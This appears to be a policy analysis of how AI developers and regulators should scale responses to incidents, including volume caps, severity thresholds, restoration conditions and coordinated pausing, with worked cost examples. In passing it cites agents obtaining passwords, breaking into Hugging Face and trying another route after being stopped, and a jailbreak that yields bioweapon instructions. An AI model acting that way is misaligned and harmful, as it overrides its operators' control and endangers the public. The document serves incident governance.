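| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One severe event | An agent shuts down a hospital's computers | Stop that kind of use |
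| A rate above a limit | Serious errors reach five times their normal rate | Cut volume |
| A near miss | An agent obtains passwords but does not use them | Limit agents' permissions and number |
| A failed evaluation | A new test draws weapons advice from a released model | Block the function or withdraw the model |
| Loss of monitoring | The system that checks agents' actions breaks down | Pause agents that nobody can monitor |

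Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention and tested them on ten cases. Three events trigger escalation even if nobody has been harmed yet: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the escape of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. A developer can often detect such an event but not its consequences, so a developer that waits for evidence of harm may never see it.

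For less extreme harms, a trigger needs a numerical threshold. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's SB 53 uses thresholds such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms use much lower ones, including 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. Both laws concern reporting, but the European figures are a better model for a deployment cap, which should start well before 50 people have died. The European rules also require firms to combine incidents that share a cause, so many small failures can together count as a large one.

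Some harms never stop completely. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If any such case were enough to trigger a cap on deployment, the cap would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting on an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, as banks do with fraud losses.

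Someone must also have the authority to act on a trigger. O'Brien and colleagues cite the cord on Toyota's production lines that lets any worker stop production. An AI company could similarly let any engineer on duty order a small, brief cut in deployment volume, and reserve withdrawal for senior staff unless the danger is immediate. Very fast failures need an automatic response. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the US firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

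### Rating how severe an incident is

Severity should determine how strong the first response is, and researchers have published several scales for measuring it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates about 1,500 incidents from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, uses a similar five-level scale. Its top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, which would be far too late to trigger a first response.

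Gomez and colleagues escalate at level 4, but even this threshold can miss serious cases. They compared the Grok images and psychological harm from chatbots with numerical descriptions of each level. Neither case reached level 4 in any single category, though both reached level 3 in several. They escalated both cases only after grouping related incidents and judging them together.

A developer should also rate the worst plausible outcome, not only the harm so far. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed Moltbook database containing 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm at 4 to 5.

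Raw incident counts can mislead too, because they give a scratched bumper the same weight as a dragged pedestrian. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) therefore compares monthly counts of driverless-car incidents with totals weighted by severity. The severity ratings depend on analysts' judgment, and the paper calls for a standard, validated scale.

### Why a mild cut can need weaker evidence

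O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for shutdown. Comparing expected losses shows when this is right.

Suppose a suspected fault, if real, does 100 units of harm a day at full volume. Halving use prevents 50 units and costs users ten, because the operator turns away the least valuable uses first. Withdrawal prevents all 100 units but costs 40, because it also affects people who have no good alternative. The expected daily cost, counting both harm and lost service, is then:

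| Chance that the fault is real | Full service | Half volume | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| 30% | 30 | 25 | 40 |
| 80% | 80 | 50 | 40 |

Full service is the best choice when the chance is below 20%, half volume when it is between 20% and 60%, and withdrawal when it is higher. Half volume is best in the middle range only because halving use causes less than half the loss that withdrawal would.

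The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common real faults are. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in 200, and a monitor detects 90% of faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. Only about 31% of its alarms will be real, which is enough to justify halving use but not withdrawing the model. If a second, independent check with the same detection and false alarm rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a real fault rises to about 98%. The operator can therefore cut use at the first alarm and wait for the second check before deciding whether to withdraw the model.

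About seven in ten of these cuts will be unnecessary. If each unnecessary cut lasts two days, seven of them lose 140 units, while three necessary cuts save a net 240. But if staff took ten days to dismiss each false alarm, the loss would rise to 700 units and the policy would do more harm than good. A low threshold therefore makes sense only if the company investigates quickly. Staff also learn to ignore warnings when false alarms are frequent, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

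### Graduated regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic case for a range of penalties in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They describe a pyramid of responses with persuasion at the bottom, warnings and fines above it, and suspension or loss of a licence at the top. A regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if a company does not cooperate, and moves down again when it does. If the only penalty is to close a company, the regulator will seldom use it, and the company knows this. A volume cap gives the regulator another option between a warning and a suspension, as California's 2026 rules do for driverless cars.

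The enforcement pyramid responds mainly to how a company behaves, but an honest and cooperative developer can still have a dangerous model. The severity of the incident should therefore determine the initial response, and the developer's cooperation should influence what happens next. A developer that shares its logs and reports bad news could stay under a mild cap on deployment volume while it fixes the problem. One that hides evidence should face withdrawal of its model, because the regulator can no longer judge whether the cap is enough.

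### Whom to restrict and what to offer instead

The target should follow from what the operator knows about the fault:

| What the operator knows | Target |
|---|---|
| The fault appears in many kinds of use and nobody knows why | All users, through a cap on total volume |
| Use is growing faster than the company can monitor it | New users |
| The fault occurs only in one feature | That feature |
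| Harm comes from actions that no person checks | Autonomous agents, by number and working hours |
| A few known accounts cause the harm | Those accounts |
| One success could be catastrophic | Everyone, through withdrawal |

Several of these may apply at once. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a group uses a frontier model in a cyberattack. The developer blocks the attackers if it can identify them, and otherwise limits access to users it has already approved. It can also restrict the number of requests and the model's riskiest hacking functions.

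An allowlist suits accidental faults, and also misuse if attackers cannot get into the listed accounts. The operator has to prepare the list in advance, as the Fable 5 suspension showed. Users who are not on the list need a fallback, and the operator should first check that the fallback does not have the same fault and can handle the extra traffic.

Agents are harder to stop than chatbots. Perez explains that after an operator stops a model, instructions it has already issued may still take effect, and the software running the agent may try another route. An abrupt stop can also do damage, which is why chemical plants shut down in a planned order. An operator could refuse new tasks first, then remove permission for risky actions, and finally complete or reverse the tasks already under way. The operator should keep the logs throughout, because investigators will need them.

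### What should end a restriction

An operator should publish its conditions for restoring service when it cuts deployment volume. Otherwise it may later choose a test it already expects to pass.

| Condition | Basis |
|---|---|
| Engineers can explain the fault and reproduce it | OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026 without knowing what had caused an outage |
| The repair passes tests based on the incident | OpenAI's replay of its long-running model's failures |
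| The repaired model completes a set amount of use without a recurrence | The rule of three |
| Outsiders check the evidence | Vaccine trials; the Wells Fargo order |
| Volume rises in steps | Staged software rollouts; Boeing's production cap |
| The restriction has an expiry date | Perez's proposal for official orders |
| A recurrence tightens the cap automatically | Waymo's second round of freeway incidents |

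Engineers may never find the cause of some faults. An operator could then keep a lower cap on use and require much more use without a recurrence before raising it, perhaps ten times the usual amount. That would be acceptable only for harms the operator can tolerate in the meantime.

O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials as an example of outside review. After a participant fell ill, an independent safety board investigated and could recommend restarting the trial, keeping it paused, or restarting it slowly with more tests. Regulators then accepted the recommendation or asked for more information. This process can be slow; AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

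Perez proposes that official stop orders expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. Each order should specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the developer has met them. Some proposals for controlling AI chips reverse the default, so that the chips stop working unless someone renews their permission. A mild cap should lapse unless someone justifies renewing it, to help prevent restrictions from lasting for years out of habit, as clozapine's did. But a restriction on a potentially catastrophic model should stay until someone takes responsibility for lifting it.

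Developers also need a way to object. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would receive a decision within five days, but the order would remain in force in the meantime.

### A worked incident

Suppose an assistant answers 50 million queries a day, and about one answer a day normally causes a serious loss. It then starts swapping digits when it copies numbers, which causes ten more serious losses a day, averaging $20,000 each. The errors appear in invoices, timetables and computer code, so there is no single feature to switch off. The previous version has the same fault, so a rollback would not help.

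The company cuts volume when staff confirm five serious errors in a day. At the normal error rate, this would happen by chance about once every nine months. A trigger of three would detect smaller faults but cause a false alarm about every 12 days.

The company keeps five million queries a day on the main model, for the users who most need it, and sends the other 45 million to a smaller model without the fault. The smaller model's weaker answers cost those users $10,000 a day in total, but the switch prevents nine copying errors worth $180,000. Moving the last five million queries would cost another $50,000 a day and prevent only one more error, worth $20,000, so a 90% cut is better than withdrawal.

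Engineers take ten days to trace the fault to a new file format and repair the model. During that time there are about ten copying errors instead of 100. On 3,000 files in the new format, the old model made 600 mistakes and the repaired model makes none, so by the rule of three its error rate on these files is below 0.1%. The format may not be the only cause, so the company also requires 15 million live queries without a serious copying error, which would rule out the old rate of one in five million. Other serious errors do not count, because including them would make a good repair fail this test about a quarter of the time.

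| Days | Queries a day on the main model | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | The trigger starts the restriction |
| 2–11 | 5 million | Engineers find the cause and repair the model |
| 12–14 | 5 million | 15 million queries without a copying error |
| 15–17 | 20 million | First step-up, with 60 million more queries without an error |
| 18–19 | 50 million | Second step-up, with two copying errors |
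| 20–21 | 5 million | Automatic cut while engineers find a second cause |
| 22–27 | 5 million, then 20 million | Both stages repeated without an error |
| From 28 | 50 million | Full service |

**Step-ups.** The cut is due to expire on day 15, so the company must make a decision by then. It adds randomly chosen users to make the traffic more like normal use. Before the second step-up, an outside reviewer checks the error counts and repeats the file test.

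Two copying errors within a week automatically cut the model back to five million queries a day. The earlier stages could have missed the fault, since one that affects one query in 50 million has a 22% chance of causing no errors in 75 million queries. At about one error a day, the cut still prevents $18,000 of harm and costs $10,000. Engineers trace the errors to scanned tables and send those files to the smaller model until they have a second repair. This scope restriction replaces most of the volume cap.

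The first gradual return, from day 12 to day 17, costs users about $50,000. If the repair had failed completely, immediate full service would have caused about $200,000 of harm on the first day, so the delay is worthwhile if the repair has more than roughly a one-in-four chance of failing. A company with better offline tests could reasonably move faster.

### When one success is catastrophic

Now suppose the fault is a trick that makes the same assistant give usable instructions for a biological weapon, and that it works on one attempt in 20. An attacker who can send 100 prompts a day has a 99% chance of succeeding on the first day. Limiting each account to ten prompts a day reduces this to 40%, but an attacker with ten accounts still has a 99% chance, so the 90% cut that worked well for copying errors provides almost no protection.

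A filter that blocks 99% of attempts that would otherwise succeed is better but still not enough. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts across ten accounts would have a 39% chance of getting through in a day. The company should withdraw the model unless it can remove the dangerous function much more reliably.

The evidence threshold changes as well. Suppose each successful attack has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected cost of $100 million. Withdrawal costs users $60,000 a day in the worked example, so it is worthwhile even if an attacker has only a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding that day. The disaster figures are guesses, but if the trick were confirmed and attackers were using it, withdrawal would still be right even if the $100 million estimate were several hundred times too high.

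A period of use without a known recurrence is also poor evidence that the repair worked, because a successful attacker would hide the attack. The company would need skilled outsiders to attack the repaired model, and if they failed, they might have lacked time or skill. O'Brien and colleagues call for an "extremely high bar" before a developer redeploys a model capable of catastrophic failure, and suggest decommissioning it if no adequate repair exists.

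### When other developers' models may share the flaw

A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on its rivals' models too. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing for dangerous capabilities in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
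2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it further, and also pauses the development and deployment of similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The antitrust risk depends on how companies coordinate. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and none if the law requires a pause. A contract between competitors is much riskier, because US courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without weighing their benefits. Separate agreements with a shared auditor fall in between.

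For most incidents, it would be enough for developers to warn one another, test their own models for the flaw within a day or two, and cut use only if they find it.

Industry leaders have recently shown more interest in slowing down together. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development in September. Perez notes that such proposals do not specify how to stop a system already in operation.

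### Four positions on the first response

For frequent, tolerable failures of unknown cause, cutting deployment volume is usually the best first response, provided the cut has an expiry date and someone is working on a repair. In the first hours after an incident, the operator usually doesn't know the cause or even whether the alarm is real. A cut limits the damage, keeps essential users connected and is easy to reverse. Critics object that it can look like decisive action while the fault remains, as with Grok's paywall. They are right about harms that one determined user can cause.

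A strict rule to withdraw first may be safer than relying on companies' judgment, because companies tend to act too late. Perez used two language models to classify incidents from a public database and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 cases. In 340 of those cases, someone had the means to stop it but did not. But the database mostly records things that went wrong and seldom includes successful early stops. A strict rule would also give companies a strong reason to hide incidents. It is best kept for potential catastrophes and for companies that conceal evidence.

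**Restricting only the dangerous function** burdens the fewest people, as with Fable 5's classifiers. If the operator knows which function is at fault and can block it reliably, a general cap adds little. On the first day, though, the operator often doesn't know which function is at fault or whether it can be blocked reliably. In the worked incident, engineers could restrict scanned tables only after three weeks, so the cap was useful first and the narrower restriction later.

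A company can keep a model in full service while repairing it. Heavy traffic reveals faults quickly and shows sooner whether a repair has worked, and no one has to switch to a less safe product. Netflix detected faulty releases quickly and OpenAI soon rolled back GPT-4o, but OpenAI was slow to notice the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A company also earns the most from this option, so its own assurance that it can respond quickly is not enough. It should have to demonstrate its detection and rollback times in unannounced drills before an incident, and cut volume automatically if it fails to meet those times during a real incident.
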